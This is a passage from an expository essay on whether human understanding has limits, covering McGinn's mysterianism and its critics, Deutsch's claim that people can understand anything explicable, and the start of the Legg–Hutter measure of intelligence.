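Children learn to speak from a limited and messy sample of sentences, which many different grammars would fit. The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they manage this because they are born expecting a particular type of grammar. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he applied similar reasoning to the ideas humans can form in science, and divided the questions that puzzle people into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot.

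In Chomsky's view, the structure that gives a mind its scope also limits it. Expectations work this way in a guessing game where someone reads out 2, 4, 8 and asks what comes next. A player who expects each number to double says 16, while a player with no expectations cannot answer, because infinitely many rules fit those numbers. But if the next number is 14, because the gaps grow by two each time, a player who can think only of doubling will never work out why.

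Chomsky thinks the properties that let people learn some languages make others "unlearnable", and that a "science forming faculty" likewise opens some theories to people and closes others. Alien scientists with a different faculty might have true theories that no human could understand. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. The philosopher Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, illustrates the distinction with heredity, which was an unsolved problem before the discovery of DNA but never a mystery. Some questions that people are working on now may be mysteries, but Chomsky gives no sharp test for telling which.

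### Limits from animal descent

Chomsky considers such limits a truism. He writes that if humans are "part of the organic world", then human understanding should have "fixed scope and limits, like any other natural object" (quoted in Demircioglu 2016, *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*). Haeckel had also started from humans' animal ancestry, but concluded that nobody may call a scientific problem permanently insoluble.

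Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, report that recent writers draw opposite conclusions from human evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection would not have given our ancestors the brainpower to understand the whole universe if they could raise children without it. Others argue that our ancestors survived by understanding the world, so human brains ought to be able to understand it. Neither argument is decisive. People have many abilities that their ancestors never needed, such as reading, so the lack of a need does not show the lack of an ability. And our ancestors' understanding of deer and weather does not guarantee that anyone can understand electrons.

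Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, argued for limits on thought without relying on evolution. He called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation prevents it from having certain significant beliefs. He reasoned that anything that learns must have some mental structure, which bricks, for example, lack. He could not see how a mind could have such structure without being restricted in what it can believe. This argument would apply to machines as well as people, although different machines might have different limits.

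Fodor also held that every simple concept is innate and that learning only combines them, so we may lack the concepts that true science requires. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett joked that on this theory Aristotle had the concept of an airplane from birth but never got around to using it.

Vlerick accepts that the mind's structure restricts how people can represent things, but denies that it must restrict which things they can represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points on a surface. One uses a pair of coordinates, while the other picks a square in a grid, then a smaller square inside it, and so on. Perhaps neither can think in the other's way, but both can locate the same point as precisely as they like.

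His example shows that a restriction on methods need not put any subject out of reach, though it can. If the second creature always divides its squares into tenths, a line on its grid will fall exactly three-tenths of the way across, but none will ever fall exactly a third of the way. Whether human minds have a gap of this kind depends on details of their structure that neither Chomsky nor Fodor could supply.

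### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the British philosopher Colin McGinn tried to show that the mind–body problem is a mystery humans cannot solve. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot, such as electrons. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot think about them, and McGinn sees no reason to expect that humans can grasp everything real.

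McGinn also describes an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume mistakenly thought human minds do. Such a mind could notice that iron rusts and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms, so it would never find the ordinary explanation. McGinn believes people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness, a question du Bois-Reymond declared insoluble in 1872.

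McGinn first argues that consciousness has a natural explanation. Life came from lifeless matter by some natural process, and consciousness is a later biological development, so some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must account for it. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain, but he argues that both routes fail.

People can learn through introspection what their experiences are like, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Attending closely to the smell of coffee, for example, reveals nothing about nerve cells. McGinn adds that people can only form concepts of the kinds of experience they have themselves. A full theory of P would explain how a bat's brain produces what the bat feels when it navigates by echoes. To understand this, he argues, people would need a concept of the bat's experience, which they cannot have. Even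 a theory that explained human experience would therefore not be a general solution.

McGinn argues that studying the brain fails for a different reason. The senses show us things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, but consciousness does not seem to be made of smaller things arranged in space. He asks readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.

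Scientists often explain what they see by something they cannot see, so McGinn must also argue that people could not infer P, the property of the brain that would explain consciousness, from what they observe. He suggests that people arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. Extending what they see in a brain in this way would give them only more things of the same sort. Even if they formed hypotheses more freely, he argues, they would add only what they needed to explain their observations. In his view, physical observations of the brain always have a physical explanation, so they would never lead anyone to P.

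This last step is doubtful, because researchers can combine different kinds of evidence. They can record people's brain activity while asking what they feel, then look for a theory that explains why the two go together. Such a theory would have to mention consciousness, because that is part of what it explains. McGinn could rightly answer that combining two sets of concepts does not produce the missing concept that links them, but this does not show that nobody could invent that concept.

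McGinn leaves open whether other minds could understand P, the property of the brain that he thinks explains consciousness. He calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some minds could and others could not. Arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to people. He thinks most closed problems are closed only relatively. A mind that could think about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, somewhat as people think about numbers, might find the problem of consciousness easy. But McGinn writes that our descendants will be stumped however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form concepts as people do now.

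### Questions that a monkey cannot ask

In a review of a book of McGinn's essays, Dennett accepted that some things may be permanently beyond human understanding, but he thought the comparison with monkeys did not support McGinn's claim about consciousness. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it can't understand the question either. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he wrote. People do understand questions about consciousness, so McGinn needs a real example of a creature that can definitely understand a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. McGinn's imaginary Humean mind would qualify if it existed. McGinn also says that people born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, but Dennett objects that he gives no argument for this.

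The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003, claiming in a passage quoted by Demircioglu that understanding a question is "necessarily coupled with understanding its possible answers". If so, nobody could ask a question whose answer was closed to them. The claim fits a question such as "Is it raining?", where anyone who understands the question knows what both answers would mean, but it fits requests for an explanation less well. Ancient Greek doctors could ask what caused a plague without having any concept of bacteria. They could have learned the concept, but being able to ask the question did not guarantee that they could. Kriegel also allowed that some solutions may evade us, which is hard to reconcile with his stronger claim.

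Demircioglu defends the comparison by distinguishing two ways an animal can be closed to a property. In linguistic closure, the animal cannot grasp the property because it does not understand questions. Dennett's point may show that people, who have language, are not closed in this way. In non-linguistic closure, understanding questions would not help. Dogs cannot tell red from green, and a dog that learned to talk still would not see the difference. People can ask what it is like to be a bat, but many philosophers think they still cannot know. If this second kind of closure occurs in animals, it could occur in people too, however good they are at asking questions.

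In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a separate reply to Kriegel, Demircioglu also rejects both Kriegel's objection to the comparison and his direct argument that the problem of consciousness cannot be closed to us. The defence in the 2016 paper has a modest aim. Demircioglu compares McGinn's reasoning to that of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in being lit by the sun and having moons. Such an argument gives a reason to take the idea seriously, but not a basis for choosing which planet to visit. Demircioglu also points out that it is unclear whether the closure McGinn claims for P is linguistic or non-linguistic.

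Dennett's second argument was based on language. Chomsky and Fodor both emphasised that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett asked why those should not include the sentences that best explain free will or consciousness. He later imagined a library containing every possible book, where one volume of under 500 pages must be the best short account of consciousness in plain English.

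But knowing the grammar of a sentence is not enough to understand it. Most English speakers can see that "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" is about a kind of space, but have no idea what it means. A mathematician could explain each term using simpler concepts, but only to a listener who already has those concepts. If people lacked a basic concept needed for an explanation, the best book in the library might be one that nobody could follow, or one that English could not express. Dennett's argument therefore works only if people already have, or can acquire, all the basic concepts they need. Deutsch later defended a similar claim.

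If Dennett is right about the monkey, a subject entirely closed to humans would not puzzle them either, because nobody would know there was anything to ask. David Wolpert, an American physicist and computer scientist, took up this possibility in his essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022). He calls language perhaps the most important aid to thought that people have developed, but stresses its limits. Human language and mathematics both consist of finite strings of symbols. Wolpert asks whether people find mathematics so effective because reality has that form, or because they cannot conceive of anything that doesn't.

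Wolpert poses this as a question and does not claim to have found a limit. A finite string can describe something infinite, as "all the even numbers" does, so writing mathematics in finite strings does not obviously restrict what it can be about. If it does, the restriction would also affect any machine that works with finite strings of symbols. Wolpert's question still exposes a weakness in using people's bafflement to judge what they can never understand. People are baffled by consciousness, which they may one day explain, and they would not be baffled by something they had no inkling of.

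### A correct theory that nobody finds intuitive

McGinn's definition of closure treats grasping a property and understanding a theory as much the same thing. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, separate them. Representational closure means that people can never produce a true theory of something. Psychological closure means that they can never make intuitive sense of the true theory, even when they have it. People could have either kind of closure, both or neither.

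| Can people find the true theory? | What can they make intuitive sense of? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The planets going round the sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum mechanics |
| No | Only a false theory | A philosopher who is content with a wrong account of consciousness |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone supplied it | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

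Mathematics has simple cases of the second situation. A square has four corners, a cube has eight, and each extra dimension doubles the number, so a four-dimensional cube has sixteen. Mathematicians can work out many other facts about this shape, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case. The theory assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each route an electron could take to a spot on a screen. To find the chance that the electron arrives there, physicists add the amplitudes for all the routes and square the total. Suppose a barrier has two slits, and the amplitude for reaching a certain spot is 0.1 through either slit. With one slit open, the chance is 0.1², or 1 in 100. With both open, it is 0.2², or 4 in 100, four times as high instead of twice. At another spot, the amplitudes might be 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to zero, so no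 electrons arrive there when both slits are open, although some would if either slit were closed. In the full theory, amplitudes are complex numbers, but the method is the same.

Anyone who can square a number can follow this calculation, and experiments agree with the theory extremely well. People therefore have representational access to this part of the world. Yet it is hard to make sense of an electron that could pass through either slit but fails to arrive because both are open. Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

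Boudry and colleagues use the example of quantum physics against McGinn. If he says that people are closed to the quantum world, then a science can be highly successful despite closure, and a science of consciousness might be too. If he denies this, then being bewildered by a subject is very weak evidence that people are closed to it. Boudry and colleagues also point out that people once found it absurd that the earth moves, or that invisible organisms can kill a person.

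Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn's arguments concern only psychological closure. That is fair to some of them, such as his invitation to imagine a property, P, that would remove the mystery. But he also argues that observing the brain could never lead scientists to the right theory. Quantum mechanics does not answer that argument, because physicists developed quantum mechanics to explain physical measurements, whereas McGinn claims that no physical measurement needs P to explain it.

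The two sides may also want different things from a theory. Suppose neuroscientists found equations that correctly predicted, from a brain scan, everything a person would feel. Boudry and colleagues could count this as representational access. McGinn could reply that the equations would not explain why those brain states feel like anything, much as du Bois-Reymond had argued about atoms.

### Paper, instruments and other people

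Dennett also objected that McGinn had considered only our "naked brains." He argued that people no doubt can't grasp long division without pencil and paper or something similar, but that they don't have to do all their thinking in their heads. Vlerick makes the same point by noting that nobody estimates how much a crane can lift by measuring its operator's muscles. He also answers McGinn's remark that people can walk naturally and swim with effort, but should not even attempt to fly, by pointing out that people fly in airplanes.

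McGinn could reply that the airplane does the flying, not the passenger. A computer might likewise produce a theory of consciousness that its users could check but not understand. The same difficulty arises in an example that Vlerick takes from a 2005 paper by Rellihan, in which a colour-blind man learns which objects are red by asking his wife. He can then sort red things from other things correctly, which gets round his limitation for most practical purposes, but he still does not know how red looks to her.

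Vlerick's stronger example is Einstein. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had argued that people can only conceive of space and time as separate and absolute, so a supporter of closure could once have inferred that relativity was humanly unthinkable. But Einstein used mathematics as scaffolding to form the concept himself.

Boudry and colleagues extend this into a story about alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and report that people will never understand curved space-time or quantum states unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet the report turned out to be wrong. The story shows how easily an observer can mistake the limits of an unaided brain for the limits of human understanding, although it doesn't show that every such report would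 be wrong.

Scaffolding also includes other people. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the work behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle, but the physicists understand it collectively. Collaboration greatly extends what a group can know, but it is less clear that it helps with a missing concept. If a hundred people each lack the concept, the group lacks it too, unless working together helps one of them to form it.

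McGinn describes a hard limit, which people cannot pass whatever they do. Boudry and colleagues think a soft limit is more likely, where each advance takes more effort than the last but none is impossible. They compare this to sinking into a swamp instead of running into a wall. Physicists' experience with quantum mechanics supports their view. Beginners have to trust the mathematics even for simple results. With practice they learn to think of amplitudes as something like waves on water, which can also cancel each other out, and experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. No single picture is completely right, but different pictures can correct for one another's faults. A soft limit could still stop progress in practice if the next advance took more effort than people could ever put in.

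Boudry and colleagues demand that anyone who calls a problem a mystery show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to solving it. This is a high standard, but people have occasionally met something like it. Lindemann was able to prove that a ruler and compass can never square the circle because mathematicians already knew exactly which lengths those tools can construct, and he showed that the required length was not among them. McGinn has no comparable knowledge of which concepts people can form, or of what P is.

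McGinn later suggested, in work that Vlerick describes, that people understand things only by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, as words combine into sentences, and that consciousness does not break down in this way. Vlerick doubts that all human science fits this description, citing epidemiology, which relies heavily on statistics. Even if all science so far does fit, the people who create a new science may think in a new way.

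### What the comparison with animals supports

McGinn has returned to the biological argument in posts on his blog. In *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, he compares the brain to the heart, which pumps blood but would be no use for pumping up tyres. He also asks how the two halves of the brain, each specialised and limited, could combine to produce something unlimited. But limited things can sometimes do this, as when people use only ten digits to write any whole number.

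In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn proposes as a law of biology that every organism can know some things and not others. He doubts Chomsky's idea that a mind must be bad at some things because it is good at others, noting that some animals can see behind them as well as in front. He argues that evolution leaves minds limited because greater ability takes more energy and would not help the organism survive. But he concedes that people know many things they don't need for survival, as by-products of useful faculties, and that other subjects have to be considered case by case. We therefore cannot determine from his law whether consciousness is closed to humans.

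The comparison with rats and monkeys makes it reasonable to think that some thoughts are closed to humans. Every other known species has such limits, humans descend from such species, and nobody has shown that the human mind is exempt. Deutsch's argument for universality, if it succeeds, would show that it is. Without that argument, the lack of a clear example is only weak evidence against closure, because nobody could state a truth that people cannot think.

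However, the comparison with monkeys does not show that any particular question is closed to people. People know that monkeys cannot understand electrons because people understand electrons and can see how far monkeys are from doing so, not because monkeys have failed for a long time. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to make the same judgement about people.

McGinn still holds that people will never explain how the brain produces consciousness, according to Closer to Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary he approved in June 2026. But in *Mysterian News* (2026), he told a reader that he would not rule out artificial intelligence finding the answer, because it does not have the biases of creatures that rely on their senses, though people might not be able to understand the correct solution. Current language models learn largely from human writing, so they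 may have picked up the same biases. If a machine produced a theory that passed every test but that no one could follow after years of teaching, that would be much better evidence of a human ceiling than the comparison with monkeys is.

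## Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything explicable, from 2011

McGinn compared human minds with those of monkeys and concluded that some explanations are probably closed to people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch compares human minds with computers and concludes that people can understand anything that can be explained. Barnum (2012), reviewing the book, credits him with major and lasting contributions to the theory of quantum computers, but Deutsch bases his claim about people on an older result about ordinary computers. Above a fairly low level of complexity, they can all carry out the same calculations and differ only in speed and memory.

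### One machine that can imitate any other

In 1936 Alan Turing tried to define what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. He described an imaginary machine with a long tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, changes it or leaves it alone, and moves one square left or right, according to a fixed list of rules. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, and repeats this until it finds a 0 or a blank, where it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

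Rules like these are only text, so they can go on a tape too. Turing designed a machine that reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out. Given enough time and tape, this universal machine can do whatever any other machine of this type can. A phone is a universal machine apart from its limited memory, so it can play chess or work out taxes without new parts.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, connects these machines with people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, states it in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017): a person with unlimited resources could compute a function of whole numbers if and only if some Turing machine could. One direction is easy to accept, since anyone can follow a machine's rules, such as those for adding one. The other is that the machines can carry out any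 step-by-step method a person could follow. Nobody has found a counterexample, but logicians still disagree about whether the thesis is the kind of claim that can be proved. Yampolskiy writes that some experts consider human-level intelligence special because of this thesis, and not out of vanity.

### What no computer can do

Turing also showed that no machine of this type can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever. A machine that could do this would be very useful. For example, every even number above 2 that anyone has checked is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved that all of them are. A program could search for an exception and stop if it found one. Anyone who knew whether that program would ever stop would know whether an exception exists.

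The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Suppose a programmer has written a checker that always gives the right answer. She could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When she gives Contrary its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way. So no checker can be right about every program, and a better computer would not help, because the proof does not depend on speed or memory.

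Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931, which defeated Hilbert's hope for a single set of rules that could settle all of mathematics. For any set of axioms and rules for arithmetic whose proofs a computer can check, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that is true exactly when the rules provide no proof of it. If the rules proved the statement, it would be false. So if the rules prove only truths, the statement is true and they cannot prove it. Mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but there will be another truth that the enlarged set cannot prove.

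In a paper he read in Oxford in 1959, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that this limit does not apply to people. He said that for any machine that produces proofs, there is a formula the machine cannot prove but a human mathematician can see is true. He concluded that no machine can be an accurate model of the mind.

The standard reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true if the machine's rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. A machine can prove that too. To conclude that the formula is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for a page of familiar axioms, but rules that captured everything a mathematician could ever prove might fill a library. Experts can be wrong even about a short list, as the logician Gottlob Frege was when he built his life's work on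 axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

Another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." The sentence is true, because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everybody else can assert it consistently, but that doesn't show that they have a superior kind of mind.

Deutsch does not think these limits restrict understanding, so he does not need people to escape them. In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether some interesting problems might be insoluble. Deutsch replied that if the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down and study its properties. They would lose some ability to predict, but they could still understand the world. The halting problem supports his view, since people cannot solve it but understand why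 they cannot. A mathematical truth that follows from no axioms people have reason to accept would be a harder case, because mathematicians usually explain why something is true by proving it.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the view that the world is explicable and that people can create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He does not expect them ever to finish, and says in Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that the world will never be perfect and that "we shall always be at the beginning of infinity". Condorcet had also predicted endless discovery, but Deutsch further claims that nothing explicable is permanently beyond people's understanding.

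Deutsch thinks the power to explain arrived in a jump, as universality often does. For example, writing a million in basic Roman numerals takes a thousand Ms or a new symbol. Once a digit's position affects its value, ten digits are enough to write every whole number, and no other system can reach more of them. Deutsch believes our ancestors crossed a similar line, and he calls anyone past it a universal explainer.

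The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. In the book, Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed or memory, people can add both, as they have always done with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no extra equipment could supply, then in his view Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch compares this to believing in the supernatural, since anyone can imagine a realm that only superhumans understand.

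Deutsch told Patel that this would hold even if certain ideas required a special part of the brain. If someone were born without the part needed for love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could give them the missing ability by sending the same signals to the rest of the brain and adjusting the same chemicals. He concluded that an artificial mind could be faster or have a larger memory, but could not have thoughts that are impossible in principle for people.

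Deutsch's answer to Rees has to assume that people are universal explainers, which is what Rees doubts. A theory that only aliens could understand would still be explicable, so the fact that something can be explained does not show that people can explain it.

Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is fairer as a complaint about evidence. He says that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, as Turing did for the halting problem. Otherwise, one could just as well claim that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. This is a good reason to doubt McGinn's confidence about consciousness. But someone who says only that some unnamed subjects may be closed to human understanding isn't offering an explanation. Malthus made the same point about limits that nobody can specify.

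### From computing to explaining

An admirer's essay, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, claims that the Church–Turing thesis implies that universal explainers exist. But the thesis covers only what people can calculate once they have a method. It doesn't settle whether they could find the method or understand what it achieves.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written Chinese questions by following a book of instructions in English. His answers might be perfect, but he does not know what any of them mean. Now suppose the instructions describe, cell by cell, the brain of an alien who is thinking about physics. With enough time and paper, the man could carry them out. Some philosophers would say that the whole system of man, book and paper then understands the alien's physics. Even if they are right, the man himself may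 not understand it, so universality does not guarantee that he can understand every thought he can simulate.

A mind that can write an idea down may also be unable to find it. A program that prints every possible string of letters and spaces will eventually print the best book in Dennett's imaginary library. But there are 27⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷, strings of just 40 characters. Printing them at a trillion a second would take more than 10³⁷ years, and someone would still have to pick out the right one. People instead make guesses that build on what they know, but which guesses occur to them depends on how their minds work. A mind might produce new ideas forever without producing a particular one.

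Deutsch told Patel that a person's range depends on both hardware and software. He guesses that even an ape's brain could run a fully human mind, after intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have nearly all the hardware that explaining requires, yet they explain nothing. Similarly, a phone that contains only a program for noughts and crosses is a universal computer, but it can do nothing else until somebody installs another program.

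The argument therefore depends on the human program being able to reach every explanation. Critics point out that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so people may be stuck with some built-in way of thinking, as Chomsky believes. Deutsch replies that an inborn program can still be changeable, and that people do change a great deal through learning. But he has no proof comparable to Turing's. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had defined exactly what all the other machines were, whereas nobody has an exact definition of an explanation or of the program that people run. Deutsch acknowledges part of this in the book, where he calls it a guess that every true artificial intelligence would be a general-purpose explainer.

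Patel suggested that animals might have a limited creativity, and that human creativity could be limited too. A cat can learn to open a door by jumping on the handle, without seeing another cat do it. Deutsch credits this to an inherited program so sophisticated that it works in places the cat's ancestors never saw. He contrasts the cat with a dog caught in a bush, which shakes itself but has no idea that it could get out by making things temporarily worse. This is much like Mivart's treatment of Darwin's monkeys. Deutsch may well be right about cats. But on his account a limited program can cope well with new situations, so people's success with new problems doesn't prove that their own program has no limits.

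If all people are universal explainers, anyone should be able to understand what the cleverest can. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thinks that, barring brain damage, these adults could learn quantum computing if they wanted to and had the background. He compares them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to study it. He may be right about reading, which hundreds of millions of people have learned once they had schools.

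Deutsch's claim is less convincing as an account of all differences in ability. Patel cited studies in which the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlated at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents in both families might respond, without noticing, to some unidentified trait that the twins share. Patel reasonably found this less plausible than a direct genetic effect on the brain. But Deutsch's main claim could be true despite these studies, because people might inherit differences in speed and memory and still be able to reach the same ideas eventually.

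### A thousand trillion steps

"Eventually" can be a very long time. A year has about 32 million seconds, so a person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years for 10¹⁵ steps. With 50 steps to a page, printed on one side, the record would make a stack of paper about 2 million kilometres high, or five times the distance to the moon. A computer doing ten billion steps a second would finish in a little over a day.

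In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) proposes using this kind of calculation to show what people cannot learn. If learning something would take a person more than 120 years, a generous lifespan, no human can learn it, even if a computer could learn it in seconds. At one step a second, a person would complete fewer than 4 billion steps in 120 years, and the same computer would complete them in less than half a second.

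Deutsch would let the person use a computer, but then it is unclear what the person understands. If a computer checks a proof of 10¹⁵ steps and finds no errors, a mathematician may have excellent reason to believe the theorem and still not know why it is true.

Some cases have a shorter method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁵ one at a time takes about 10¹⁵ steps. Anyone who notices that the first and last numbers add up to the same total as the second and second-last, and so on, can instead multiply 10¹⁵ by 10¹⁵ + 1 and halve the result in a minute. The short method also explains the answer better. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so the practical objection applies only where no short explanation exists. As with Condorcet's argument, nobody knows how common such cases are.

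A related objection is that a universal machine needs unlimited memory, which neither people nor computers have. People can keep making more memory as they need it, although the universe might eventually run out of material. Deutsch told Patel that he doubts there is any such limit. If there is one, it would apply to machines as well.

### When more becomes different

The computer scientist Toby Walsh has argued that thinking faster would not be enough for a dog to learn chess. Yampolskiy thinks a dog might learn it after thousands of years of training. He points out that an Intel 286, a computer chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but a faster version of the same chip could.

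Both can be right, depending on whether the chip already has the necessary program. With speech-recognition software, the old chip would produce the right words hours late, and a faster chip would produce them soon enough to be useful. Without that software, the faster chip would also fail, only sooner. A difference in speed can therefore amount to a difference of kind in practice, since an answer that takes 32 million years is useless, but speed does not supply a missing ability. If Deutsch is right about people, a speed superintelligence would differ from them only in speed, as the fast chip differs from the slow one. If Rees is right, some machine might understand things that people cannot, just as people understand things that a dog cannot.

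Adding equipment to a brain also makes it harder to say whether an ability belongs to the person or the equipment. Someone who plays the moves a chess program gives her can beat the world champion without understanding any of them. Someone who studies with the program for years may come to see why the moves are good, and can then use the ideas in positions she has never met. Only the second player has understood more, and Deutsch's extra hardware would have to help as the program helped her, by changing what the person can think rather than just supplying results.

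Suppose surgeons add artificial parts to a woman's brain until those parts do 999,999 of every million steps in her thinking, and she then understands the alien's physics. If the change was gradual and she remembers her earlier life, it is natural to say she is the same person, just as a child who cannot follow algebra is the same person as the adult who later can. But the adult could not explain semiconductors to the child she was, and the augmented woman might likewise be unable to explain the physics to anyone with an ordinary brain. People would then have no ceiling in the sense that any of them could become someone who understands, but an ordinary human brain could still have one, even with the help of books and computers. Deutsch's argument about augmentation supports the claim that people have no ceiling in this sense much better than it supports the claim that ordinary brains have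 none.

### General or merely broad

Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence is broad but specialised. He calls a mind general only if it can learn anything that any other mind can learn, and says people do not meet this standard. He quotes at length from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, a software engineer. Chollet thinks that what people call general intelligence covers only tasks that fit within human experience. Intelligence tests do not show this, because their designers include only questions that people can answer.

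One of Chollet's examples is planning a route through a set of towns. People are fairly good at finding a short route but much worse at finding the longest one. They do worse at this than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited town.

Yampolskiy adds an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order, LeCun says, the person would never learn to see properly, even if the operation were done in infancy. All the information would still arrive, but the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Machines can also do things that people apparently cannot learn, such as telling from a photograph of the back of an eye whether a person smokes.

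These are good examples of specialised skill, but people can work around most of them by explaining the problem. Researchers know the rule about the farthest town and can follow it. Nearby points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so an engineer could work out from recordings which fibres belong side by side and build a device to put them back in order. Yampolskiy limits his claim to what people without computers can learn efficiently, whereas Deutsch allows them computers and as much time as they need. Much of what each man says could therefore be true.

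Chollet and Deutsch disagree about whether explaining is specialised. Chollet holds that people are born with assumptions that determine which problems they can solve, while Deutsch thinks people can criticise and replace any assumption. People's guesses often come from intuitions about objects, causes and other people, and those intuitions may be as poorly suited to some subjects as the visual brain is to signals from scrambled optic nerve fibres. The history of physics supports Deutsch so far, but it includes only the assumptions that people managed to replace.

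Yampolskiy also concludes that a fully general artificial intelligence would already be a superintelligence, and that the change from one to the other would therefore be sudden. This follows only from his definition of "general". If a company built a machine with exactly human breadth, nobody could use his definition to predict how soon a broader one would follow.

### Deutsch on current AI

Deutsch has long distinguished the AI that companies build from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can create explanations as people do. In a recorded talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin say that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGIs would be people, so shackling them would be slavery. Deutsch was still making the distinction in July 2026, when he led a discussion on the limitations of large language models for the University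 of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

The sociologist Harry Collins reached a similar verdict in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* in 2026, days after OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Collins accepts that computers' speed and endurance let them make discoveries that people cannot, but only where someone has already fixed the rules or cleaned up the data. A program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s, but it worked from data that already fitted them. He thinks real science requires taking part in a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. He bases this on how scientists work together. Deutsch argues from what a program can do, and on his view the right program could join such a community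 as a full member.

Others accept Deutsch's claim about what people can understand but doubt that it is reassuring. The interviewer in Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* was puzzled by Deutsch's belief that AGIs would be no more dangerous than people, and asked whether faster ones could outcompete us. Faster AGIs could do so even if we could understand everything they did.

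In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch at an event in Berlin what would change his mind. Altman imagined a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, and it would be good evidence that a machine can create explanations. But Deutsch could judge the machine's account only if people could follow it, so he could not use this test to recognise a machine whose best explanations were beyond human understanding.

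## Limits on any mind, and how far above humans they lie, from 2012

Even if Rees is right that a machine could understand things people cannot, it would still face limits that apply to every mind. IQ cannot show those limits because it only ranks people against one another. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does not refer to people. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that receives information and acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

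### The highest possible score

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment could be a game, a maze or a whole simulated world. At each step the agent does something, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The measure covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and adds up how well the agent does in each:

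intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × V

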